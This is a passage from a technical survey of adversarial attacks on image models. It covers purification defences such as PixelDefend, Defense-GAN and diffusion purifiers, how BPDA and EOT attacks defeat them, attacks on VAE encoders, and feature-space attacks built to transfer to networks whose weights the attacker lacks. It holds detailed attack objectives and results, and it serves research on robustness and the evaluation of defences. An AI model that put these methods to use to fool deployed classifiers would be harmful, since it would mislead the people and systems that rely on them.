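Finding the exact most probable image within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the input takes too much computation, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually made the images less probable. PixelDefend instead goes through the pixels in order. For each colour channel, it picks the value within $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ of the original that has the highest probability under the PixelCNN, then uses the changed image to predict the next value. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ was 16 colour levels out of 255, twice the attack budget of 8. A much larger limit would let the method replace every image with the same highly probable one.

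The abstract reports that accuracy against the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 32% to 70%. The 70% result combined adversarial training with an adaptive version of PixelDefend, whose threshold Song and colleagues set using knowledge of the possible attacks. Without adversarial training, PixelDefend raised accuracy from 0% to 46% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%.

The attacks in these tests targeted the classifier without the purifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack both together by passing gradients back through every purification step. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computation the attack had left all 100 images unchanged. The researchers took this as evidence that such attacks are hard to find, but released their code and invited others to try.

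### Projecting an image onto a generator's range

Defense-GAN does the repair in latent space. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a Wasserstein GAN on clean images and, for each incoming image $x$, looked for the code whose generated image is closest to it:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. Because this search can get stuck in poor solutions, Defense-GAN starts from 10 random codes, runs 200 gradient descent steps from each, and keeps the best result.

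Suppose images have only two pixels and the generator can produce only images whose pixels are equal. If an attacker changes $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$, Defense-GAN removes the change by projecting the image back to $(0.5, 0.5)$, the closest image the generator can produce. If the attacker instead changes the original to $(0.6, 0.6)$, the projection leaves the change intact because the generator can produce that image. Defense-GAN therefore relies on the generator reproducing clean images well and on harmful changes leading away from the images it can produce.

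An earlier defence, MagNet, used an autoencoder to move images towards the data manifold. Wiyatno and colleagues note that PixelDefend closely resembles it. An attacker can pass gradients through an autoencoder in one step, whereas Defense-GAN puts 200 steps of gradient descent between the image and the classifier. Samangouei and colleagues considered this an advantage. In their white-box tests on MNIST, four classifiers defended by Defense-GAN were between 91.6% and 98.9% accurate, while accuracy with MagNet never exceeded 19.1%.

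The same tables give reason to doubt the white-box results. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as much damage. But with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3, one protected MNIST classifier was 98.8% accurate against the white-box attack and 93.1% or 91.4% accurate against black-box attacks, depending on the attacker's substitute network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the same classifier was 87.9% accurate against the white-box attack and only 58.6% or 47.9% accurate against the black-box attacks. The white-box attacker evidently had poor gradients, so the white-box results are weak evidence of how robust the system was.

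Samangouei and colleagues also mention that the defence depends on a well-trained GAN and that the number of steps is hard to choose without knowing the attack. With too few steps, the defence reconstructs clean images poorly, and with too many, it reproduces some of the adversarial noise.

### Attacks that include the shield

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, including PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Seven of them, including these two, relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that their design deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. A long chain of repeated computation can do this because gradients shrink or explode as they pass back through it.

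Their way around the problem uses the fact that a purifier $g$ is supposed to change an image very little. The attacker runs the purifier normally, but treats it as if it had returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

where the right-hand side means the classifier's gradient at the purified image. This method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), gives slightly wrong directions, but over many iterations they are good enough. It reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier with PixelDefend to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and colleagues had reported. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone, which kept 47%.

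The ten hours of computation that Song and colleagues reported aren't evidence that PixelDefend is robust either. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because attacking it takes longer. An attacker may have much more computing time than a researcher wants to spend on one experiment.

For Defense-GAN, they first considered a perfect projector, one that always finds the closest generated image. To attack it, they searched the generator's codes directly:

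$$\min_z \; \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier is wrong. The resulting image looks like $x$, and a perfect projector would leave it unchanged because the generator can already produce it. This search always succeeded on MNIST, with changes only about 1.46 times as large as those needed against an unprotected classifier. It resembles the latent searches of Zhao and colleagues and of Song's 2018 group, except that it also keeps the pixels close to a given image.

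These images didn't fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search by gradient descent doesn't recover the exact code and the image it returns often no longer has the harmful change. An attack using BPDA succeeded 45% of the time, leaving the classifier 55% accurate. The defence's remaining robustness thus came from its imprecise projection, and a better optimiser would have weakened it.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed most of this gap in a 2019 revision of their paper. They also searched the generator's codes, but required the attack to survive small errors in the projection:

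$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[\mathcal{L}\!\left(C\!\left(G(z)+\sigma\tfrac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right), y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z)-x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label, $\tau$ random noise, $\sigma$ its size, and 784 the number of pixels. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class outscores the true one. At every step, the attacker averages over 100 noise samples, so the search moves towards images whose neighbours the classifier also gets wrong. This averaging is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), a general method for attacking randomised defences.

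Accuracy fell to 3% when Defense-GAN used the long projection that Athalye and colleagues had tested, and to 5% with the original 200 steps and 10 restarts. The attack budget was fairly generous, at an L2 distance of 4.0, or about 0.14 per pixel (root mean square), which is more than the changes in the encoder attacks on MNIST digits by Kos and colleagues. However, the result still contradicts Samangouei and colleagues, who had claimed high accuracy when the sign method could change every pixel by 0.3.

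### A guarantee for a projecting shield

Jalal and colleagues also derived a bound on how much any such shield can change its answer under attack. They used a simplified defence, Invert and Classify. For an image $x$, it runs gradient descent to find a code $z$, rejects the image if $\|G(z) - x\|_2 \ge \eta$, and otherwise returns $C(G(z))$. To derive the bound, they take the worst disagreement between any two similar generated images:

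$$V^* = \sup_{z,z'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta+\varepsilon$$

The guarantee assumes that the attacker changes a real image $x$ into $x'$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length, and that the defence accepts both. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the codes it finds for them. Each generated image lies within $\eta$ of the image it replaces, so by the triangle inequality

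$$\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2 \;\le\; \|G(z)-x\|_2 + \|x-x'\|_2 + \|x'-G(z')\|_2 \;\le\; 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

The pair $z, z'$ is therefore one of those over which $V^*$ takes the maximum, so the loss between the two outputs can't exceed $V^*$. This bound holds even if gradient descent doesn't find the best code. It also holds if an attacker controls how the projection goes wrong, which was the weakness in the evaluation by Athalye and colleagues.

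To use the bound, the defender has to know $V^*$, and finding it is a hard optimisation problem. A search can find pairs with a large disagreement, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. The experiments therefore don't certify any actual classifier.

Even if the defender knew $V^*$ exactly, the bound could not guarantee that small changes to an image never change its label. A generator is a continuous function, so its images form one connected set, in which a 4 can turn gradually into a 9. Any classifier that gives these images more than one label must therefore label some almost identical images differently. The bound can only limit how sharply the classifier's confidence changes.

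The guarantee does not cover rejected images or changes larger than $\varepsilon$. It compares the outputs for two images but does not require either to be correct, so a classifier that makes the same mistake on both satisfies it. It also does not cover unrestricted adversarial examples, which have no original to compare with. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that images made by a generative model may similarly defeat Defense-GAN, because they contain no added perturbation to remove.

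### Training on pairs of codes

Because the projection alone didn't protect the classifier, Jalal and colleagues used the search for bad pairs to train it. Their robust manifold defence chooses the classifier's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mu \, \sup_{z,z'} \mathcal{L}\big(C_\theta(G(z)), C_\theta(G(z'))\big) + (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y^{(i)}, C_\theta(x^{(i)})\big)$$

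where the pairs of generated images must again be close together. The first term penalises disagreement and the second keeps the classifier accurate on the $N$ training images. Ordinary adversarial training searches around each training image, among hundreds of pixel values. This search has fewer dimensions and can find weaknesses between training images.

On MNIST, the generator was the decoder of a VAE. Jalal and colleagues started with an adversarially trained classifier, then alternated one training step on 50 bad pairs with five passes of ordinary adversarial training. After about ten rounds, they compared the resulting classifier with ones trained by the original method and by TRADES, another form of adversarial training. The table gives accuracy against 40 steps of PGD.

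| Largest change (Euclidean length) | Adversarial training | TRADES | With pairs of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

The second row is suspiciously good. A much larger budget should make an attack noticeably more successful, and Athalye and colleagues list a failure to do so as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. Here the larger budget lowered the new classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point, compared with 14 and 22 for the others. The robustness may be real, but Jalal and colleagues report only PGD attacks, with 40 or 100 steps. An attack that doesn't use gradients would have been a useful check.

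The method also depends on the quality of the generator. With a poor generator, the allowed distance between the two images has to be larger, and the classifier learns to ignore differences that matter. When training used too many generated pairs, the classifier could overfit to flaws in the generated images and be left guessing on real ones. On CelebA, a gender classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of pairs before training and 22% after. None of the original pairs had fooled the complete system, which includes the projection, so this result concerns the classifier more than the full defence.

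*Fortified Networks* (2018) moves the defence into the classifier's hidden layers, because learned features have a simpler statistical structure than pixels and so are easier to model.

### Purification with diffusion models

Newer defences use diffusion models, which generate far better images than the GANs of 2018. The defender adds noise to the incoming image to mask the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise step by step. The process is partly random, so the same image can produce a different result each time.

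These purifiers are hard to test because they are random and run in many steps, and BPDA is a poor test for them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression leave clean images almost unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers alter them considerably. An attacker who treats a diffusion purifier as if it returned its input unchanged therefore gets bad gradients. The study also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation so that it does less harm.

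*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that re-evaluations lowered earlier robustness claims, and that one of them estimated robust accuracy at 45.83%. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, can also overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers when it lacks usable gradients. Researchers now use memory-saving methods to compute gradients through the complete diffusion process. They also combine PGD with EOT, averaging each step over several random runs of the purifier.

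Testing a purifier against attacks takes a great deal of computation. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) uses 200 steps of PGD, and *NADD* (2026) averages over 20 random runs. An attack with both settings would run the purifier 4,000 times for each image, and each run can take hundreds of denoising steps. Both papers therefore measure robust accuracy on only 512 test images. For a defence with an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a smaller gain over a defence tested on other images is weak evidence of improvement.

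In a smaller test, *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack started with 64 correctly classified images, could change each pixel by up to 8/255, and took two days on two A100 graphics cards. After 100 steps of PGD with EOT, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine of the 64 images. Some failures may not be due to the attack, because the purifier's randomness can make the classifier mislabel an image on its own.

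Diffusion purifiers have made both attacks and reliable evaluations harder, but the history of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN is a good reason to distrust any accuracy measured against a weak attack. Purification works better for people who want to edit protected photographs, because the owner has to publish the perturbed photograph before the editor chooses a purifier to remove the perturbation. When a purifier protects a classifier, the defender has to commit to it first and the attacker can adapt.

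### Measuring how well an autoencoder resists

Robustness is harder to measure when the VAE itself is the target, because a reconstruction can be partly wrong. The table shows the resistance scores reported by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, averaged over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. Higher scores mean more resistance, and the maximum is 100. DRAW, the VAE that works in repeated steps, can use an attention mechanism that restricts each step to part of the image.

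| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that both the repeated steps and attention make DRAW more resistant. This is true of the averages, but an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Without attention, the 16-step model scores 75 against the latent attack but 26 against the output attack, about the same as a plain VAE. Increasing the number of steps from one to 16 raises the lower of DRAW's two scores from 19 to 26 without attention, and from 33 to 47 with it. DRAW with attention still resists better than the plain VAE, but by much less than the score of 95 suggests.

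The very high scores could also have the same cause as Defense-GAN's. With 16 steps, the attacker has to pass gradients through a long chain of computation, and Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used one optimiser for all models. Since the output attack exposed weaknesses that the latent attack missed, a better attack might also lower the score of 47.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, measured the damage to the code and to the picture separately. For the code, they used

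$$\Omega = \sum_{x^r}\sum_{x^a} \text{SKL}\big[q(z|x^a),\, q(z|x^r)\big]$$

where $x^r$ is the original image, $x^a$ the attacked one, and SKL the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between their code distributions. For pictures, they used a measure of structural similarity that runs from 0 to 1. In a successful targeted attack, the two inputs look alike while the attacked reconstruction resembles the target more than the original.

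They also gave an untargeted attack that needs no target image. For small changes, the encoder's mean moves by approximately $J\epsilon$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the code with respect to the pixels. The attacker therefore solves

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le 1} \; \|J\epsilon\|_2^2$$

which gives the direction in which a small change to the image moves the code furthest. The limit on $\epsilon$ gives the problem a finite solution. The untargeted attack by Kos and colleagues had no such limit and usually failed.

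### Smoother encoders and worse reconstructions

An attacker needs a smaller pixel change when the latent code responds steeply to the pixels, so an obvious defence is to make the encoder smoother. Cemgil and colleagues (2020) trained smoother encoders, and Barrett and colleagues (2021) derived certified bounds from limits on the steepness of both the encoder and the decoder.

Limiting the encoder's steepness alone isn't enough, because the decoder can cancel the effect. Suppose the encoder halves every code and the decoder doubles it again before using it. The encoder is now half as steep, but the attacker only has to move the code half as far, so the attack needs the same pixel change as before.

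In a VAE, the noise in the code limits this kind of rescaling. If a smoother encoder places codes closer together while the noise stays the same size, their distributions overlap, and the codes lose information about which image the decoder should reconstruct. The decoder then produces something like an average of the candidates, without their fine detail.

The $\beta$-VAE makes the trade-off explicit by giving more weight to the Kullback–Leibler term in training. Kuzina and colleagues trained $\beta$-VAEs on Fashion-MNIST with several values of this weight. The first column of results shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, and the second shows the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives the test images a higher probability.

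| $\beta$ | Divergence from the prior | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 234.9 |
| 1 | 15.1 | 233.9 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 235.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 239.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 250.6 |

The divergence is an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the image. At a divergence of 3.9, a code can reliably distinguish only about 50 ($e^{3.9}$) equally likely images, compared with millions at 15.1. The log-likelihood measures the model's overall fit rather than the sharpness of its reconstructions, but it also worsens as $\beta$ rises above 1.

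In return, the model gained only limited robustness. Camuto and colleagues had found in 2020 that $\beta$-VAEs tend to be more robust by a measure of their own. Kuzina and colleagues' results agreed for the code, since $\Omega$ fell as $\beta$ rose. But the attacked reconstructions still resembled the target more than the original, and the attacked inputs stayed as close to the original as before. The rescaling argument may explain this, because $\Omega$ falls when all the distances between codes shrink, even if the attack damages the reconstruction just as much.

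Making an autoencoder more robust lowers its reconstruction quality when the method removes information from the code, but the two goals don't always conflict. An autoencoder that copied its input would reconstruct it perfectly, and an attacker could change the output only by changing the input by the same amount. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that autoencoders with better reconstructions resisted attacks better.

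### Several levels of codes

A hierarchical VAE uses several levels of latent codes. The higher levels tend to hold the general features of an image and the lower ones the details, so an attacker might have to control many levels at once. In 2019 Willetts and colleagues proposed combining such a hierarchy with a modified training objective to make VAEs more robust. According to Kuzina and colleagues, Willetts's group also noticed that a hierarchy of up to five levels gave no extra robustness without the new objective.

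Kuzina and colleagues attacked NVAE, a much deeper hierarchical model trained on CelebA faces. They matched only the highest levels of the code to the target's. The table gives average similarities for 45 attacked images.

| Levels in the attack | Attacked and original input | Attacked and target reconstruction | Attacked and original reconstruction | $\Omega$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 270 |
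| 2 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 281 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 328 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 803 |

With two levels, the attacked reconstruction was much closer to the target than to the original, although the input had changed very little. It took on the target's hairstyle, smile and gaze or head direction, but with a similarity of 0.65 it was far from an exact copy. That would be enough to make a face look like someone else's, but probably not to turn one contract into another.

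With eight levels, the attack no longer reached the target, but $\Omega$ was almost three times as high. Part of the increase probably comes from summing the divergence over more levels. An attack can change the code a lot while changing the picture only a little, so $\Omega$ is a poor measure of robustness on its own.

Kuzina and colleagues computed an anomaly score by replacing some levels of the encoder's code distribution with the prior. The attacked faces scored higher than real images at every setting, so a receiver could use the score to reject them. However, the attacks weren't designed to keep the score low, and an attacker who knew about the check could add the score to the attack's loss.

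## Moving hidden features towards those of one target image

The encoder attacks on VAEs adapted an earlier attack on ordinary classifiers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) made a barely visible change to one image so that a classifier's hidden features for it resembled those of another image. They posted the first version of the paper in November 2015, about a year before the first encoder attacks. Their method requires the classifier's weights, but later researchers extended the idea to networks whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

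### One image with another image's features

A class can cover a large region of feature space, so Sabour and colleagues weren't surprised that small changes to an image often move it into another class. They set the stricter goal of matching the features of a single guide image from another class. To do this, they minimised the squared distance between the guide's features and the altered image's features at one layer, while allowing each pixel to differ from the source by at most 10 of the 255 colour levels.

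They tried this on 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, using the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a standard classifier. Although the objective does not use labels, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time and never the source's. When they attacked other networks directly, the guide's label appeared 97–100% of the time.

In CaffeNet's last hidden layer, the attack reduced the distance to the guide's features to 12% of its original value. Under the same pixel limit, it reduced the distance only to 66% in the second convolutional layer, which is close to the input. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. The altered features also looked statistically normal for that neighbourhood, while features from an ordinary attack on the label did not. A defender who only looks for unusual features in that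 layer would therefore probably miss the attack.

The method also worked on untrained networks. With random weights, the distance in the last hidden layer fell to 26% of its original value, and with random orthogonal weights it fell to 12%, as in the trained network. Matching features in one network is therefore no evidence that the features are meaningful or that another network shares them.

On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. The attack also worked less well on handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures. For some of these, Sabour and colleagues had to loosen the pixel limit until traces of the guide became visible. The later encoder attacks on digits also needed visible changes.

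### Why a change to hidden features might transfer

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues explained why adversarial examples transfer between models by how close the models' decision boundaries are. These are the surfaces in input space where a classifier's label changes. On MNIST, an adversarial change needed an average length of 1.64 to cross one network's boundary, and a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from that point. An attack that goes a little further than necessary will therefore often fool both networks. Transfer isn't inevitable, though. They also built a version of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

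They studied only untargeted attacks. For a targeted attack to transfer, the two networks' boundaries must lie close together and the second network must also have the attacker's chosen class on the other side. The images that Sabour and colleagues made often crossed another network's boundary without landing in the guide's class.

According to the shared-features account, networks that learn the same task from similar data probably need similar features, even if they process them differently to reach a label. If so, an attacker who changes a feature in one network may change the corresponding feature in another. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) based this hope on earlier evidence that one network's intermediate features can be reused in another.

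In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) made the account more specific by proposing that a network first builds features suited to the task and then, in its later layers, processes them in ways specific to that model. On this account, an attacker should target the transition, where the network has formed its concepts of the classes but hasn't yet adapted them to its own output. However, they identified the transition as the layer where targeted success peaks, so the account is hard to refute without an independent measure of where the transition occurs.

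The two explanations are compatible. In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues also assumed that different networks have similar decision boundaries and that the classes lie in similar directions from one another in feature space. Without these similarities, moving towards a class in one network could mean moving towards a different class in another.

### Pushing features away from the original

Feature matching moves an image's features towards those of a chosen target image, whereas feature disruption moves them away from their original values. Suppose the original features are $(0,0)$ and the target's are $(3,4)$. Moving to $(3,4)$ or to $(-3,-4)$ disrupts the features equally, since both points are a distance of 5 from the original. But $(-3,-4)$ is 10 from the target, twice as far as the original features were.

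Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, added disruption to an ordinary untargeted attack. They looked for the altered image $x'$ within the pixel budget that maximises

$$J(x', y) + \lambda \sum_l \|T(f_l(x)) - T(f_l(x'))\|_2 + \eta \sum_i |R_i(x'-x)|$$

Here $J$ is the classification loss and $y$ is the network's original prediction. The second term sums the changes in the features over the chosen layers. The function $T$ replaces the size of each activation with its square root, so a few large activations don't dominate. In the last term, $R_i$ averages the perturbation over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood of pixels. This rewards smooth perturbations, which the networks' filters are less likely to average away. The weights $\lambda$ and $\eta$ balance the three terms.

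The benefit depended heavily on the attacker's network. Zhou and colleagues computed attacks on Inception-V3 and tested them on four other ImageNet classifiers. Their method reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 31% on average, compared with 70% for the basic iterative method and 51% for the momentum iterative method, which steadies the attack by accumulating gradients over the steps. With Inception-ResNet-V2 as the attacker's network, Zhou's method and the momentum method both reduced the other classifiers' accuracy to 37%. With VGG-16 as the attacker's network, Zhou's method did slightly worse than the basic iterative method, reducing accuracy to 27% compared with 25%.

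Zhou and colleagues explained the VGG-16 result by its gradients, which are several orders of magnitude larger than those of the deeper networks. A loss computed in the middle of a deep network gives the attacker gradients that haven't shrunk by passing back through the later layers. This could explain part of the improvement, even if the networks don't share features. Smoothing alone can't explain the improvement, because smoothing without the feature term made the attack from Inception-V3 slightly worse against two of the ordinary networks.

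*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) instead uses a network's intermediate features to modify an existing adversarial example so that the example fools more other networks.

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, dropped the classification loss altogether. Their Feature Disruptive Attack shares its acronym with the Feature Distribution Attack of 2020, which instead moves features towards a target class. It sorts the original activations into a set $S_l$ that presumably supports the current prediction and a set that doesn't, then weakens the former and strengthens the latter:

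$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty < \epsilon} \; \sum_l \Big( \log \|f_l(x')_{j \notin S_l}\|_2 - \log \|f_l(x')_{j \in S_l}\|_2 \Big)$$

At each position in the image, $S_l$ contains the activations that are above the average across all channels. If four channels have the values 4, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 2, so the attack tries to lower the first two and raise the others. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a crude way to find the activations that support a prediction, but it needs neither a label nor a target image.

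Ganeshan and colleagues argued that ordinary attacks change the label but leave much of the original image in the hidden features. Their best evidence comes from a photo-captioning program, whose developers had started with an Inception-V3 classifier and adjusted its weights during two million further training steps. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked only the original classifier, then gave the altered pictures to the captioning program. Attacks on the classifier's output lowered CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, from 103 to between 47 and 49, while the disruptive attack lowered it to 4.9. Captions for pure noise scored 2.8.

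That is strong evidence that a network shares features with one derived from it, but weaker evidence that networks starting from different weights share features.

The method wasn't always the strongest at changing labels. With full access and a budget of 4 colour levels, it fooled PNASNet-Large 99.0% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the best version of PGD. But it fooled VGG-16 97.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% for PGD. Two of the adversarially trained networks have identical results in all 12 numbers, so one row is probably a copying error.

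### The Activation Attack

In the Activation Attack of 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues returned to feature matching and designed it for targeted transfer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) counts it among the first attacks of this kind. It minimises the distance between the altered image's features and the target's in the attacker's own network:

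$$J_{AA}(x', x_t) = \|f_l(x') - f_l(x_t)\|_2$$

Apart from the missing square, which doesn't affect which image is best, this is Sabour's objective. The new part is the search. Sabour and colleagues used an expensive optimiser, while the Activation Attack takes ten sign steps with momentum:

$$m_{k+1} = m_k + \frac{\nabla_{x_k} J_{AA}}{\|\nabla_{x_k} J_{AA}\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_k - \alpha\,\text{sign}(m_{k+1}),\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

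The accumulated gradient $m$ starts at zero. Each step moves a pixel by $\alpha = \epsilon/10$, so the total change can't exceed $\epsilon$. In the main tests $\epsilon$ was 0.07, or about 18 colour levels, nearly twice Sabour's usual limit.

The attacker picks a target class at random and searches a small library of its images, 100 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. The target is the image whose features are furthest from the source image's. A nearer image would be easier to reach, but a distant one may lead deeper into the target class.

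Inkawhich and colleagues tested the attack on images that both networks had originally classified correctly. The table gives targeted success rates at the best layer, with ResNet-50 as the victim. The results on the attacker's own network come from *Supplemental Material* by Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019).

| Data and attacker's network | Layer | Own network, momentum method | Own network, Activation Attack | Victim, momentum method | Victim, Activation Attack |
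|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 21 | 99.05% | 99.76% | 42.53% | 75.13% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 6 | 91.41% | 99.31% | 37.72% | 55.64% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 7 | 99.99% | 20.08% | 2.25% | 2.57% |

Inkawhich and colleagues chose the best layer after seeing the results, which favours their attack. This advantage can hardly explain the attack's lead of 33 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but it could easily explain its lead of 0.3 points on ImageNet.

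The layers that transferred best only partly fit the shared-features account. On CIFAR-10, the best layer of VGG-19 was layer 6, near the middle, but the best layer of DenseNet-121 was layer 21, the last one tested before the class scores. On ImageNet, the early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 transferred better than the late ones. If networks share more features in their middle layers than in their last ones, the two DenseNets should have behaved more alike. Perhaps accurate networks on an easy task have similar features almost all the way to the output. The CIFAR-10 networks had error rates below 7%, compared with about 25% for the ImageNet networks.

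Which layers worked well depended little on the victim network. An attacker can therefore test the layers against a second network of their own, then use the best one to attack the real victim.

Inkawhich and colleagues also looked for signs of a good layer that could be checked without a second network. The best layers separated the classes well. Attacks from them moved images less in pixel space overall, but further along the two directions in which the clean data vary most. They conceded that this evidence wasn't conclusive. They then used these signs alone to choose layers for networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Across five victims, targeted success was on average 10 points higher than with the momentum method when the attacks were made on DenseNet-121, and 13 points higher when they were made on VGG-19. The signs thus identified good layers, but showing that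 these were the best would have required testing the others.

### The limits of a single target image

In their 2020 paper, Inkawhich and colleagues named three limits of the Activation Attack: it works only as a targeted attack, it depends on one carefully chosen image of the target class, and it had low success on ImageNet.

The restriction to targeted attacks matters least. On ImageNet, the attack rarely produced the chosen label, but it made ResNet-50 mislabel 80.6% of the images. The momentum method caused errors on 47.8%, but it was also targeted. An untargeted version would have been a fairer comparison for an attacker who accepts any error.

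The low targeted success on ImageNet is more serious, and the 2019 paper and its supplement give different explanations for it. The paper attributes it to differences between the networks, whose decision boundaries may be less alike because the networks are less accurate. But the attack reached the target class only 20% of the time on the attacker's own network, so most attempts failed before differences between networks could matter. Of the attempts that succeeded on the attacker's network, ResNet-50 also assigned the target label to 8.6%, compared with 2.3% for the momentum method. This favours feature matching, although the 20% may have been the easiest cases.

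The supplement has a better explanation for the failure on the attacker's own network. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a much larger feature space, so an image can move towards one target example and still stop outside the target class. An attack with a single guide image can still succeed, though. Sabour and colleagues had reached the guide's class 95% of the time on ImageNet with a smaller pixel limit. They worked in the last hidden layer and, in at least some of their tests, allowed up to 500 optimisation steps instead of ten. However, other networks seldom gave their images the guide's label. An attacker may have to choose between a late layer, where matching features almost guarantees the label, and an earlier one, where attacks transfer better.

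In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues suggested aiming at the centre of many target examples instead of one image. Kos and colleagues had already tried using the mean code of a class as the target in attacks on VAEs. But Inkawhich and colleagues probably got the idea from feature matching in classifiers, because they discuss Sabour's attack as a predecessor and cite Kos's work only in a general list of attacks. A centre still doesn't show where a class ends. In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues replaced the distance to a target with a trained estimate of the probability that an image's features belong to the class.

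## Moving hidden features into a target class's distribution

The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) replaces the single target image of the Activation Attack with a trained classifier. The attacker changes an image's pixels until this classifier assigns the image's hidden features to the target class, then tries the image on a victim network whose weights they don't have. Inkawhich and colleagues presented FDA at ICLR in 2020. They discuss Sabour's feature matching and the Activation Attack as earlier work, and cite no attack on VAEs.

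### A small classifier for each layer and class

The attacker needs a pretrained network $f$ of their own and the labelled ImageNet training set. For a layer $l$ and a class $c$, they pass the training images through $f$ as far as layer $l$. They then train a small network $g_{l,c}$ to tell whether the resulting features came from an image of class $c$. It has two hidden layers of 200 units and a single output, which estimates the probability

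$$g_{l,c}(f_l(x)) \approx p(y=c \mid f_l(x))$$

The weights of $f$ stay fixed. The attacker cuts $f$ off at layer $l$ and attaches $g_{l,c}$ for the target class, so gradients can pass from the estimated probability back to the pixels.

Every combination of layer and class needs its own classifier. Inkawhich and colleagues looked at 14 layers of DenseNet-121, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have taken 14,000 classifiers for that network. They began instead with ten random classes, including "goose", "cannon" and "fire truck". Later they trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes, but only at the best layer of DenseNet-121 and the best layer of ResNet-50.

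### The three objectives

Plain FDA looks for the change $\delta$ that most increases the target class's probability:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; p(y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta))$$

The "minimise source" version also lowers the probability of the image's original class, which requires a classifier for that class too:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \lambda\, p(y_{tgt} \mid f_l(x+\delta)) - (1-\lambda)\, p(y_{src} \mid f_l(x+\delta))$$

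The "feature disruption" version instead adds a reward $D_l$ for any movement away from the original features, measured relative to their size:

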